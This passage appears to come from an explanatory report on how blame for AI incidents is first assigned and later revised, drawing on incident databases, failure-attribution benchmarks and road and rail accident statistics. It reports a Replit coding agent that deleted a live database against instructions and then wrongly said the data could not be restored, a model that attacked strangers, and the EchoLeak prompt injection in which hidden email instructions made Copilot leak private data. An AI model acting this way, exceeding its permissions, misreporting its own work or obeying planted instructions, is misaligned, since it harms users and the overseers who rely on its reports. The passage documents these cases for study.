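Amazon's response to the Kiro outage was similar. Both companies blamed an individual's action and then introduced a review that would have caught it. An organisation's changes after an incident can therefore be a better guide to what it thinks went wrong than its press statement, although organisations also make changes as a precaution. US courts generally don't allow such changes as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

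The companies that sold an AI system tended at first to blame something else. Amazon blamed permissions, Anthropic blamed a test environment, and xAI blamed an employee. People with no AI product to defend were more willing to blame the AI, as Albanese and the critics after Minab did. As in the pharmacy example, self-interest and incomplete information probably both shaped these accounts. Amazon could inspect its access settings, whereas most of the critics after Minab knew only that Claude was used somewhere in the system.

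Carro and Lagnado's experiments suggest that wording also affects blame, since readers blamed the user less when the researchers described the AI as two components instead of one. "Misconfigured access controls" and "harness failure" separate the model from its surroundings and place the fault in the surroundings. "Rogue AI" treats the model, its permissions and the people who set them as a single culprit.

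Blaming the wrong condition leaves the others in place. If Anthropic had acted only on its July verdict, it would have closed the internet connection but kept a model whose reasoning had led it to attack strangers. Anthropic had already said in July, however, that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour and needed more training. After Minab, blaming only Claude could lead the Pentagon to replace the model and keep the outdated list, while blaming only the list could leave commanders approving targets faster than anyone can check them.

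## Incident databases and automated tools as sources of blame

Researchers and regulators can still find an AI incident in a database, with a company's name attached, after news coverage ends. These databases rely mostly on press reports. Engineers have also begun asking language models to read a failed AI agent's logs and identify the step that went wrong, which makes the answer dependent on what the logs contain.

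### From press report to database entry

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database through a public web form, and an editor reviews it before publication. An entry groups the articles about one event under a date and a description, and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and those allegedly harmed. Submitters propose these names after reading the coverage. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), they need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred.

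The database defines the developer as whoever produced the AI system or part of it, and the deployer as whoever is responsible for it in use. Neither definition depends on who caused the harm, so being named in either field is not a finding of blame. An entry on the invented pharmacy case would list the agent's developer and the pharmacy on the first day, and still list both after the final report.

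To correct an entry, someone usually has to submit a newer article or persuade an editor to rewrite the description. Editors cannot demand evidence, so when a company disputes a claim, as Cruise did over the delayed ambulance, they can record the dispute but not resolve it. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues about giving up the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out. A submitter who stops looking is most likely to miss late findings, such as the NTSB's on the Tempe crash. Entries written by software can also become outdated, as the OECD's entry on Minab did.

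Some entries also list a technical cause, which classifiers infer from public information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. Its entry gives the cause as "distributional bias", which roughly means skewed data. An investigator with access to the developer's records might have found a more specific cause, such as bad instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. The label could be correct but too vague to help anyone prevent a repeat.

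### How often anyone responds

Richards and colleagues downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known and whether they were the same organisation. Two of the researchers tagged the groups harmed, using categories they developed as they read, and checked each other's work. They then studied the 48 incidents that editors had marked as having a response, reading 638 reports.

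Those 48 incidents are 5% of the total, so 95% had no recorded response. The database defines a response as a public statement from whoever allegedly developed or deployed the system. Only 5 of the 163 reports tagged as responses met that definition, so at most five incidents (0.5%) drew an official company response. The other tagged reports contained remarks companies made to journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims, parents and legislators. Richards and colleagues don't give a share for incidents that led to an official inquiry. They mention a "probe" by Microsoft, but elsewhere they call it an internal inquiry, not a formal investigation.

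The 95% figure is a poor measure of how often companies stay silent. Editors began tagging company responses only in 2023, and even since then they have tagged one for just 5.8% of new incidents. In the cases described earlier, Amazon, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla all gave public explanations, usually within days. Those cases were unusually prominent, but they suggest that companies respond publicly far more often than the tags indicate.

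The study's best-known finding is that identifying the responsible party doesn't lead to more accountability. The developer and deployer were the same organisation in about 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response. Most incidents in this unknown group involved deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people), and one set of fake nudes at a New Jersey high school accounts for 21 tagged responses. When nobody knows who made a deepfake, any response has to come from someone else. The group's larger share of incidents with a response therefore reflects how strongly parents and legislators react to deepfakes, and isn't evidence that anonymous culprits are more accountable than companies.

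What companies said when journalists or regulators asked is more useful for studying early verdicts. They often blamed a third party or the user. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor the model. *Sports Illustrated*'s publisher, accused of running articles by fake AI-generated authors, said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. Once submitted, such statements become part of the evidence in the database, and no one has to test them first.

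### How a model assigns blame from a log

In *automated failure attribution*, a language model reads the log of a task that a team of AI agents failed, then names the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this task and introduces a benchmark for it, Who&When. The aim is to find the *decisive error*, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success, with the earlier steps left unchanged and the later ones allowed to adjust.

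Suppose the pharmacy uses a team of agents to keep 600 packs of an antibiotic in stock.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks how many packs are in stock |
| 2 | Stock agent | Opens the record: "40 cartons, 10 packs each" |
| 3 | Stock agent | Reports "40 packs in stock" |
| 4 | Planner | Calculates 600 − 40 and requests 560 packs |
| 5 | Checker | Confirms that the subtraction is right |
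| 6 | Buyer | Orders 560 packs |
| 7 | Warehouse system | Refuses the delivery because it has room for only 250 |

The failure appears at step 7, but the error came at step 3, where the stock agent confused cartons with packs. The buyer looks like the obvious suspect because it ordered 360 packs too many, though it ordered what the planner requested. If the stock agent had reported 400 packs, the planner would have requested 200 and the delivery would have fitted. Retraining the buyer would not prevent the stock agent from repeating the mistake.

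The checker could also have prevented the failure by opening the stock record. Under the European railway rules, its omission could be a causal factor alongside the stock agent's error, but the benchmark accepts only one answer. If the log contains the agents' messages but not the stock record, step 3 looks normal and nobody can find the error.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a real failure of this kind. A team of agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. Its code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but another agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer.

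### Scores on Who&When

Who&When contains 184 failure logs from 127 agent systems that were trying to answer questions through tasks such as searching the web and reading files. A program assembled the agent teams that produced 126 of the logs, each at most ten steps long. The other 58 come from one hand-built team and average about 52 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the errors. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and they discussed these until they agreed.

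Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of prompting GPT-4o. It named the agent at fault most accurately (53.5%) when shown the whole log at once, and the exact step most accurately (14.2%) when shown the log one step at a time. These figures are averages across short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the original question provided. Random guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the model did much better than chance on the agent but only slightly better on the step. In the antibiotic example, a model that blamed the stock agent at step 2 would get the agent right and the step wrong.

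Researchers improved on this considerably in 2026. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had a model start from the failed result and trace back which steps used which information. The model then listed up to four possible causes and judged whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed, without rerunning anything. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, instead gave the logs to newer models with a simple prompt.

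| Method | Model | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 19% | 4% |
| One step at a time, correct answer withheld (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 15% | 9% |
| Tracing errors backwards (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 50% | 33% |
| Simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |

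Liao and colleagues used the same model as Zhang and colleagues, so their gain comes from the method. The results for the newer models are less comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 long logs, and they give an average length of 29 steps for these logs instead of 52. With 28 logs, the gap between 36% and 39% is a single log. In November, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reported in *CoLFA* a further gain of about two to three percentage points over the best rival methods in their own tests, using at least 66% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes).

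Tools score much higher on planted errors. The benchmark Who&When Pro starts from successful runs, inserts an error and keeps the run only if it then fails, according to *ReCast* (2026). The answer key is very reliable because the researchers know what they inserted. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, found the exact step in 90.9% of these runs, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in another benchmark, TraceElephant. Their locator is a simple statistical model that compares the words and letter sequences in each step. Its high score on planted errors suggests that they often leave traces in the wording that natural errors don't. The lower figure is probably the better guide to real incidents, where an engineer who relied on the tool would start in the wrong place nearly three times out of four.

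### Disputed answers and habitual suspects

Some of the low scores reflect disagreement over the right answer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports human annotators' agreement on the critical step as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 on customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps but only 0.67 on programming tasks averaging 120. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that each failure has one correct attribution. When the researchers accepted several perspectives and sampled a model's answers repeatedly, the models did much better than earlier benchmarks had implied.

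A model's instructions can also change which step it blames. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines failed airline-booking tasks in which the official label for an omission is the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. GPT-4o's prompt didn't mention this rule, and in 32 runs of six or more steps it chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step 6 times. When researchers explained the rule to another model, its average choice moved from 28% of the way through the run to 73%. Either answer could help an engineer, but the two would lead to different repairs.

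Worse, some models blame the same party whatever happened. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), researchers planted omissions at different points in a chain of AI agents. Agents running GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link in 95% of cases, regardless of where the omission had entered. Claude's answers were more informative but still carried less than a third of the information needed to identify the right link. The agents could have left the origin blank, but did so in fewer than 1% of the cases they escalated. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, likewise found that language models asked to judge genuine accidents always named someone.

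These tools can also assign blame only from a limited set of answers. In Who&When, the answer has to be an agent and a step in the log. At the pharmacy, such a tool could name the agent's mix-up but never the password, the missing confirmation step or the backups. An "AI error" verdict from such a tool is therefore partly a result of which answers it was allowed to give.

### Agents' accounts of their own failures

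In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. When he questioned it, the agent replied that it had run the command without permission and had "panicked". It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did so with Replit's rollback feature.

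The agent correctly described what it had done, as anyone could check against the logs. But it wrongly said the data could not be recovered, and a more trusting user might have started rebuilding the database by hand. Its claim that it had panicked is the least useful part of its confession, because no log could confirm it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The agent's confession had not mentioned that this separation was missing.

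Research gives good reasons to distrust models' explanations of their own behaviour. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 study, Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used the hints said so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

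Another Anthropic study in 2025 looked inside a model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The answer was correct and the explanation sounded sensible, but the network hadn't used that method. All of these models are now old, but Anthropic's mistake in July 2026 over its own security tests also came from taking models' written reasoning too literally.

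Zheng and colleagues found a different gap, between the errors a model identifies when prompted and those that can be detected from its internal activity. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to pick out the failing step in Who&When logs. With one small model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the step in 48% of short logs, while prompting the model found it in at most 14%. They conclude that the model "knows" more than it says. That may be too strong, because the probe learned from labelled failures and the prompted model did not, so some of the probe's advantage could come from learning what errors in this benchmark usually look like.

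A model's verdict may also depend on whether it is explaining its own failure or someone else's. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) likens models' attributions to people's habit of blaming circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. Replit's agent instead blamed itself, perhaps because chatbots tend to agree with an angry user. It might have blamed something else if the user had asked a different question.

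### The evidence needed to test an attribution

The "EchoLeak" flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows how little an outsider can establish. Researchers discovered in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public record doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two failures would need different repairs. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the email, the prompts passed between Copilot's components, its reasoning text and its outputs.

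Ezell and colleagues link each kind of cause to the records that could test it. Applied to the claims that companies commonly make, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The user gave a bad instruction | The user's prompts and the developer's standing instructions to the model |
| The agent misread something | The files, web pages and tool results it received, along with its outputs |
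| An update changed its behaviour | The exact model version, a log of changes and access to the earlier version |
| Its permissions were too wide | How it gained access, what each tool allowed and the state of those tools before and after |

Evidence may be deleted before an investigator can collect it. In 2025 Anthropic kept most inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers zero-retention agreements. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation looks necessary, which helps only if somebody notices the incident before that period ends.

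*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) shows how access affects what an investigator can conclude. In its invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has *white-box* access to its internal parameters and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The financial firm has *grey-box* access to logs, prompts and tool records, so it can rule out some explanations but can't inspect the model. A regulator with *black-box* access sees only inputs and outputs, and can't tell a corrupted model from a corrupted input.

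The most informative evidence is often the hardest for the injured party to get. Training data and model parameters last for years, but usually only the developer has them. The exact text the model was reading when it erred can be lost once the request ends unless somebody logged it. In the example, the developer has updated the model by the time the regulator starts work. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore propose *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped record linking a behaviour to the model version and settings that produced it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tried their overall procedure on a set of real investigations.

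Anthropic's July review showed that white-box access doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. An investigator also has to rerun the event, changing one suspected cause at a time. Each test should preferably be run many times, because the same model can behave differently on each run, as Anthropic's research model did.

Even careful reruns can mislead if they remove only one cause. Suppose two agents each send a command to delete the same database. If one command is corrected, the other still deletes the database, so neither counts as a decisive error and both agents appear innocent. Du and Chen instead use a graded measure of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on the suspect's action. Here *k* is 1, because each command becomes decisive once the other is removed, so each agent scores ½. The scores measure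 involvement and don't have to add up to 1.

Du and Chen's system also has every agent sign its messages cryptographically, so that nobody can later rewrite the log undetected. In tests on incidents they constructed from the patterns of real robot accidents, it exactly recovered the responsibility they had built into each incident and blamed nobody when nobody was at fault. Its full guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun the system exactly, nobody has stolen a signing key, and all influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel. Many workplaces would fail the last condition, because an instruction one engineer gives another in a corridor never enters the log.

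## Statistics comparing first and later findings of cause

Few unselected lists of cases include both a first and a later finding of cause in the same terms. The best one covers fatal road collisions in Great Britain, where police who attend a crash record soon afterwards what they think contributed to it.

### British fatal collisions in 2021

In the national reporting system, STATS19, an officer can choose up to six contributory factors from a list of 77, such as exceeding the speed limit or a slippery road. The officer usually chooses them at the roadside or soon afterwards, without forensic evidence.

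In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council asked every force to choose up to six factors again, from the same list, for each of its fatal collisions of 2021. At least 18 months had passed since each crash. Police investigate every fatal collision, so by then the forces had evidence such as blood tests and reconstructions. The UK Department for Transport compared the two sets of answers in *Contributory factors in fatal collisions* (2023). Thirty-eight forces replied, covering 1,053 of the 1,271 collisions in scope.

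Officers originally recorded 2,480 factors in these collisions, and the forces later dropped 880 of them (35.5%). The later answers contained 2,705 factors, of which 1,105 (40.9%) were new.

| Factor | Collisions at first | Dropped | Added | Collisions later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding speed limit | 199 | 39 | 97 | 257 |
| Travelling too fast for conditions | 105 | 37 | 80 | 148 |
| Impaired by alcohol | 118 | 16 | 45 | 147 |
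| Impaired by drugs | 61 | 19 | 64 | 106 |
| Using a mobile phone | 14 | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Aggressive driving | 71 | 39 | 34 | 66 |
| Careless, reckless or in a hurry | 184 | 89 | 88 | 183 |
| All 77 factors | 2,480 | 880 | 1,105 | 2,705 |

For speeding, the change in the total understates how many individual records changed. Police first recorded speeding in 199 collisions. They later removed it from 39 of those and added it to 97 others, which brought the total to 257. The total rose by 58, but the record changed in 136 collisions. About one in five of the original speeding entries were removed, and 38% of the final ones were new.

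Nationally, however, the most common factors stayed much the same. The Department for Transport ranked the factors by how often police recorded them and found a correlation of over 0.9 between the first ranking and the later one. Nine of the top ten factors in the later ranking had also been in the first top ten.

Both results can hold because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose an officer blames one crash on speeding and another on carelessness, and investigators then swap the two. Both verdicts were wrong, but the national totals stay the same. Something close to this happened with "careless, reckless or in a hurry". Police removed it from 89 collisions, nearly half of the original entries, and added it to 88 others, so the total fell by only one. A ranking of 77 factors also tends to change little, because most of the rare ones stay rare even when individual cases are revised.

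An official could therefore reasonably use the early records to decide whether speeding or slippery roads deserve more money, but the records are much less reliable for explaining why a particular driver died. Similarly, the share of "AI errors" in a database of AI incidents could be about right even if many of the individual labels were wrong.

### Which factors rose and fell

"Failed to look properly" was the most common factor in the first findings, appearing in 26.6% of collisions, and fell to 21.7% in the later ones. "Failed to judge the other person's path or speed" fell from 12.7% to 11.2%. The share of collisions with either of the two speed factors rose from 26% to 35%, and the share with a driver impaired by drink or drugs rose from 15% to 20%.

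An officer at the roadside can nearly always assume that a driver who hit something failed to look. Drug use may not emerge until lab results arrive, which explains why 60% of the final drug entries were new. Alcohol entries were more stable. Police dropped alcohol from only 14% of the collisions where they first recorded it, probably because officers can test for it at the scene.

The later records often seem to replace one human factor with another. The totals don't pair the old factors with the new ones, so they can't prove this for individual cases, but all ten of the most common later factors concern the behaviour or condition of a driver or rider. Vehicle defects also appeared more often after investigation but remained uncommon, so blame seldom moved from a person to a machine. What did change was the kind of wrongdoing recorded, which matters in court because a drunk driver and one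 who failed to look can face very different charges.

### Why 35.5% is not a reversal rate

These factors aren't early blame verdicts in the strict sense, because officers record them on a form rather than state them publicly. Most collisions also had more than one factor. If police drop one of three factors and keep the others, they come closer to redistributing blame than to reversing the original finding.

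The Department for Transport counted how many factors were dropped, but not how many collisions lost all their original factors. A rough calculation suggests that the share of such collisions would be much lower than the share of factors dropped. If each factor had a 35.5% chance of being dropped, independently of the others, a collision with two original factors would lose both about 13% of the time, and one with three would lose all of them about 4% of the time. But the losses probably cluster rather than occur independently, because some police forces changed more than half of their original factors and others hardly any.

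The spreadsheet also recorded factors for the collision as a whole, whereas STATS19 links each factor to a driver, rider or pedestrian. If police first thought the van driver was speeding and later decided it was the car driver, "exceeding speed limit" would appear both times and count as unchanged, so the comparison would miss the shift in blame. The comparison would also exaggerate some small changes. Replacing "exceeding speed limit" with "travelling too fast for conditions" counts as one factor dropped and one added, although the driver was going too fast in both accounts.

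The same police forces supplied both sets of answers, and an officer may be reluctant to contradict a colleague, which would make the early records look more accurate than they were. The two sets were almost identical for London's Metropolitan Police, possibly because the force had already updated its STATS19 records with later information. This also lowers the national rate of change.

However, some of the changes may have nothing to do with new evidence, because two people can read the same file and choose different factors. The Department for Transport's *STATS19 collection and use*, updated in May 2026, describes how the recording process affects that choice. Police have been switching to a shorter list of "road safety factors", and between 2022 and 2024, speed-related factors fell as a proportion of the total in all ten forces that the researchers examined. Changes in driving may explain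 part of the fall, but interviews in five police areas also pointed to influences such as the order of the list on the screen and how busy the officer was, with one participant saying of busy colleagues that "they'll use the quickest method".

Comparing how often officers added and removed each factor gives a rough way to separate disagreement from new evidence. If officers were merely disagreeing about what a word means, they should add a factor about as often as they remove it. They did so for carelessness (88 added, 89 removed) and aggressive driving (34 and 39), which are both matters of opinion. They added drugs (64 and 19), alcohol (45 and 16) and speeding (97 and 39) much more often than they removed them, and a laboratory or a reconstruction can measure all three. New evidence probably explains most of the rise in those factors. The 2023 exercise did not include a better test, in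 which a second officer would choose factors from the original roadside information alone and that level of disagreement would be subtracted from the total.

### Police and specialists in Indiana

An older American study avoids some of these problems by using different people for the two accounts. *Tri-Level Study* (Shinar and Treat, 1977) compares police reports with the conclusions of specialist teams at Indiana University, each with a crash reconstruction expert, an automotive engineer and a psychologist. The teams began work about as soon as the police did but spent much longer on each crash, and drivers understood that what they told the team was confidential. The random sample contained 120 crashes and 219 drivers, of whom 207 appear in the comparison of causes.

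The teams distinguished direct human causes, meaning things a driver did, from indirect ones such as alcohol, fatigue and inexperience. When a team found a direct human cause, the police had found one too in 75% of cases. The figure was 36% for vehicle faults and about one in six for both indirect human causes and environmental causes, such as slick roads and blocked views.

Shinar and Treat suggest that this pattern comes partly from the job of the police, who have to decide which driver is legally at fault and so look for bad driving. Finding a brake fault may require taking off a wheel, and an officer often doesn't drive the car. Police caught only 3% of the cases in which a team blamed a view obstruction, missing 30. They also missed speed in 44% of the cases where the team found it, which fits the British evidence that first reports undercount speed. Part of that gap may come from definitions,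 because the teams counted driving too fast for the conditions and the police probably counted only driving above the limit.

Police rarely accused a driver who had done nothing wrong. They cited a direct human cause for 101 drivers, and the teams agreed on 97 of them. Omissions were more common, as the police missed a direct human cause for 33 other drivers. The teams would therefore have upheld a verdict of "driver error" almost every time, though they would often have added to it. This supports the argument in the first section that an investigator can redistribute blame more easily than reverse it.

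The record looks much worse when the police named a particular mistake.

| What police recorded | Drivers cited | Team agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Any direct human cause | 101 | 97 (96%) |
| Failing to give way | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Driving left of centre | 11 | 4 (36%) |

The last row has too few cases to support an exact percentage, but a verdict that describes the cause more precisely can be wrong in more ways. This must explain part of the difference between Indiana's 96% and Britain's 64.5% of factors kept, because the British list has 77 narrow entries. Automated tools for reading AI agents' logs have the same problem. They identify the right agent much more often than the right step. Anyone who publishes a reversal rate for AI incidents would need to state whether "AI error" is enough for a match or whether the first account has to identify the specific error.

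Agreement can also be misleadingly high when a cause is rare. The teams blamed fatigue for two drivers, and the police blamed it only for a third. The police were wrong about all three, yet they agreed with the teams on 204 of the 207 drivers, or 98.6%, because neither side blamed fatigue for the rest. Counting every cause that neither side mentioned as an agreement would make almost any early verdict look reliable. Shinar and Treat therefore preferred measures that correct for how rare a cause is.

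The study treats the teams' conclusions as the truth, but those conclusions are imperfect. A team that includes an automotive engineer will probably find more vehicle faults than one that doesn't, and some of those faults may not have contributed to the accident. Shinar and Treat cite Fischhoff's work on hindsight as a reason why an investigation after the event can go wrong. They also warn against applying the results beyond the three police agencies they studied, all in one Indiana county. The least cooperative drivers are missing from the sample, and cars and policing have changed since the 1970s.

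*Police Accident Report (PAR) Quality Assessment Project* (Greenberg, 1996) later checked the facts in American police reports instead of the causes. It compared police reports on 939 crashes in 1991 with independent reinvestigations in four parts of the country. The two sources always agreed on the month and the number of vehicles. In 3.8% to 15.5% of cases, depending on the area, they disagreed on whether alcohol or drugs were present. These discrepancies include cases where the police left the answer blank or unclear, and much of the variation came from differences in the forms. The first record of the facts may therefore have gaps before anyone disputes a cause, and the design of the form affects how many.

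### Collisions that nobody investigated

The British and Indiana figures are useful because someone re-examined most of the cases, or a random sample of them. In most fields, investigators re-examine only a few cases, chosen for a reason. This causes *selection bias*, a distortion that arises when the cases people study differ from the ones they leave out.

US railroad crossings are an extreme example. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Oversight of Highway-Rail Grade Crossing Accident Reporting* (2005) found that trains and road users collided 15,824 times at crossings between 2000 and 2004. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, investigated 53 of those collisions, or 0.3%, and the NTSB led seven investigations of its own. In 2004, the FRA investigated nine of 3,045 collisions. Of the 376 collisions that killed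 or injured at least three people, it investigated 47.

For the rest, the government relied almost entirely on reports from the railroads, which blamed motorists for more than 90% of collisions. Police also wrote reports on the crashes, but the FRA didn't routinely ask for them or for data from the locomotives' recorders. The main account of most collisions therefore came from a party involved in them, and federal officials didn't check it against other evidence.

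The railroads may well have been right. A train can't swerve, and some drivers do go around lowered gates, as a truck driver did in August 2005 in a collision that killed him and his passenger. But a motorist can also look guilty without being at fault. In January 2004 railroad employees switched off the warning signals at a crossing in Henrietta, New York, because of repeated false alarms. A week later a train hit and killed an elderly couple there. An observer who didn't know the signals were off could easily have assumed that the couple had ignored them.

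A footnote in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *The Federal Railroad Administration Can Improve Highway-Rail Grade Crossing Safety* (2007) says that the railroads' reporting form records the conditions at the scene but doesn't require a primary or secondary cause. The 90% figure may therefore reflect how somebody interpreted the railroads' descriptions. The same audit found that the FRA did not test random samples of the reports for accuracy, and that twelve railroads had reported 139 collisions late or not at all.

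If the FRA had published a reversal rate for the collisions it investigated, that rate would have been a poor guide to the others. Its inspectors normally took a case only if a warning device had malfunctioned, if people had died or suffered serious injuries in a collision with a commercial vehicle or school bus, or if at least three road users had died. The first criterion selects collisions in which the railroad is most likely to be at fault. Investigators might reject the claim that the motorist was at fault in many of these cases even if it was true of nearly all the rest.

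Selection can also work the other way, because an investigator has to hear about a collision in time. Railroads failed to give immediate notice of 115 of the 543 collisions that required it between May 2003 and the end of 2004. Their written reports arrived too late for a prompt decision on whether to investigate. FRA officials attributed the failures to confusing rules and to deaths that occurred after people had left the scene, and the audit contains no accusation that the railroads hid anything. Still, when an involved party controls the notification, the missing cases may be those in which that party was at fault.

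The FRA agreed to a one-year trial comparing police and railroad reports in eight states. This would have produced the matched data needed to compare findings, but no published results appear to exist. A later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2019) concluded that the FRA had effective procedures for checking whether crossing data were complete and accurate. This is an improvement, but the data still consist of railroads' accounts rather than independent findings on each collision.

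Coverage can be high. In 2004, the FAA conducted on-site investigations of 1,382 of the 1,484 general aviation accidents (mostly involving private aircraft) it was responsible for investigating, or 93%. It had nearly 3,000 safety inspectors, compared with about 400 at the FRA.

### Bounds on a reversal rate

A little algebra shows how much the uninvestigated cases matter. Suppose investigators examine a share *p* of all early verdicts and reverse a share *r* of those they examine. Let *u* be the share of the remaining verdicts that they would have reversed if they had looked. The overall rate *R* is then

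*R* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*u*.

Nobody knows *u*, but it can't be below 0 or above 1. Putting in those two values gives the lowest and highest possible rates:

*pr* ≤ *R* ≤ *pr* + (1 − *p*).

Suppose investigators examine 20 of 1,000 early verdicts on AI incidents (*p* = 2%) and reverse 8 of them (*r* = 40%). The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 0.8% (8 in 1,000), if the other 980 verdicts were all correct, to 98.8% (988 in 1,000), if they were all wrong. In either case, a newspaper could truthfully report that "40% of investigated verdicts were overturned".

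The gap between the two bounds is 1 − *p*, so it doesn't depend on *r*. Investigating the same 20 cases more thoroughly would give a better value for *r* but leave the gap at 98 percentage points. For the railroad crossings, where *p* was 0.3%, the gap would be 99.7 points whatever the investigators found.

The British data are much more complete. Police answered for 1,053 of 1,271 collisions, so *p* is about 83%, and they dropped 35.5% of the original factors in those collisions. If the missing collisions had about as many factors each, the share dropped across all 1,271 is between 29% and 47%. That range is wide but still usable. It accounts only for the missing replies, not for the coding problems described earlier.

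People often quote a different number, the share of all early verdicts that have been overturned. This is *pr*, or 0.8% in the example, and it needs no bounds. But it mostly measures how rarely anyone investigates. A company could cite it as proof that first accounts are 99.2% reliable, and that percentage would be even higher if nobody investigated.

The range narrows if we assume that investigators choose the most doubtful verdicts. The verdicts they ignore should then be wrong less often, so *u* is no higher than *r* and the overall rate is between 0.8% and 40%. This assumption is reasonable when investigators pick cases because the first account looks suspicious. It is much weaker when they pick cases by the number of deaths, or when the worst errors never attract attention because the company involved holds all the logs.

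A random sample works better than an assumption. Suppose investigators pick 100 of the 1,000 verdicts at random, examine all of them and reverse 20. The usual 95% confidence interval for the overall reversal rate runs from about 13% to 29%. If they instead chose 100 cases because they made headlines, adding these to the 20 cases already examined would raise *p* to 12%, and the bounds would still be 88 points apart. With random selection, however, investigators would spend time on dull incidents while more serious ones waited. The method also works only if they can get the evidence in every case they draw.

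### The nearest figures for AI

No published dataset appears to match early blame verdicts on AI incidents with later formal findings. One would be hard to build now because so few AI incidents are formally investigated. The closest substitute comes from Microsoft, where engineers must quickly decide which team should handle a fault in an online service. If that team finds that the fault isn't its responsibility, it passes the report on.

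Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems*, studied incident reports from 20 Microsoft services, including Office 365 and Skype. The share of reports that changed teams at least once ranged from 4.11% to 91.58%. It was below 10% in ten services and above 40% in five. On average, reassigning a report multiplied the time needed to reach the right team by about ten.

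More serious incidents were generally reassigned more often. Averaged across the services, the reassignment rate rose from 15% at the lowest of the five severity levels to 41% at the second highest, but fell to 1.4% at the highest. Engineers may take more care with the worst failures or bring in every relevant team at once, but these figures can't confirm either explanation. Public controversies over AI tend to involve serious incidents, so an average over all incidents might not apply to them.

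*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. It reports that many incidents in generative AI services had to move between teams, and links this to how the incidents were discovered. Customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in other services, where automated monitors caught most of the rest. A customer can see that a chatbot is giving bad answers but not which component is responsible. False alarms were also more common in the AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

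The same study suggests that the cause of an incident can't be inferred from its repair. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Engineers under pressure often went back to an earlier version instead. A company's first repair is therefore a weaker clue to the cause than its lasting reforms.

Selection is a smaller problem in the Microsoft records than in almost all the other data here, because nearly every incident ends up with some team. But the records cover internal routing, not public blame. An engineer who picks the wrong team loses some time, while a company that publicly blames the wrong party may be sued if it admits the mistake. The team that ends up with a fault may also be the one able to repair it rather than the one that caused it. Even if these differences didn't matter, the range of 4% to 92% among one company's services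 suggests that one AI developer's reversal rate would be a poor guide to another's.

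## Transport and industrial verdicts that were reversed or confirmed

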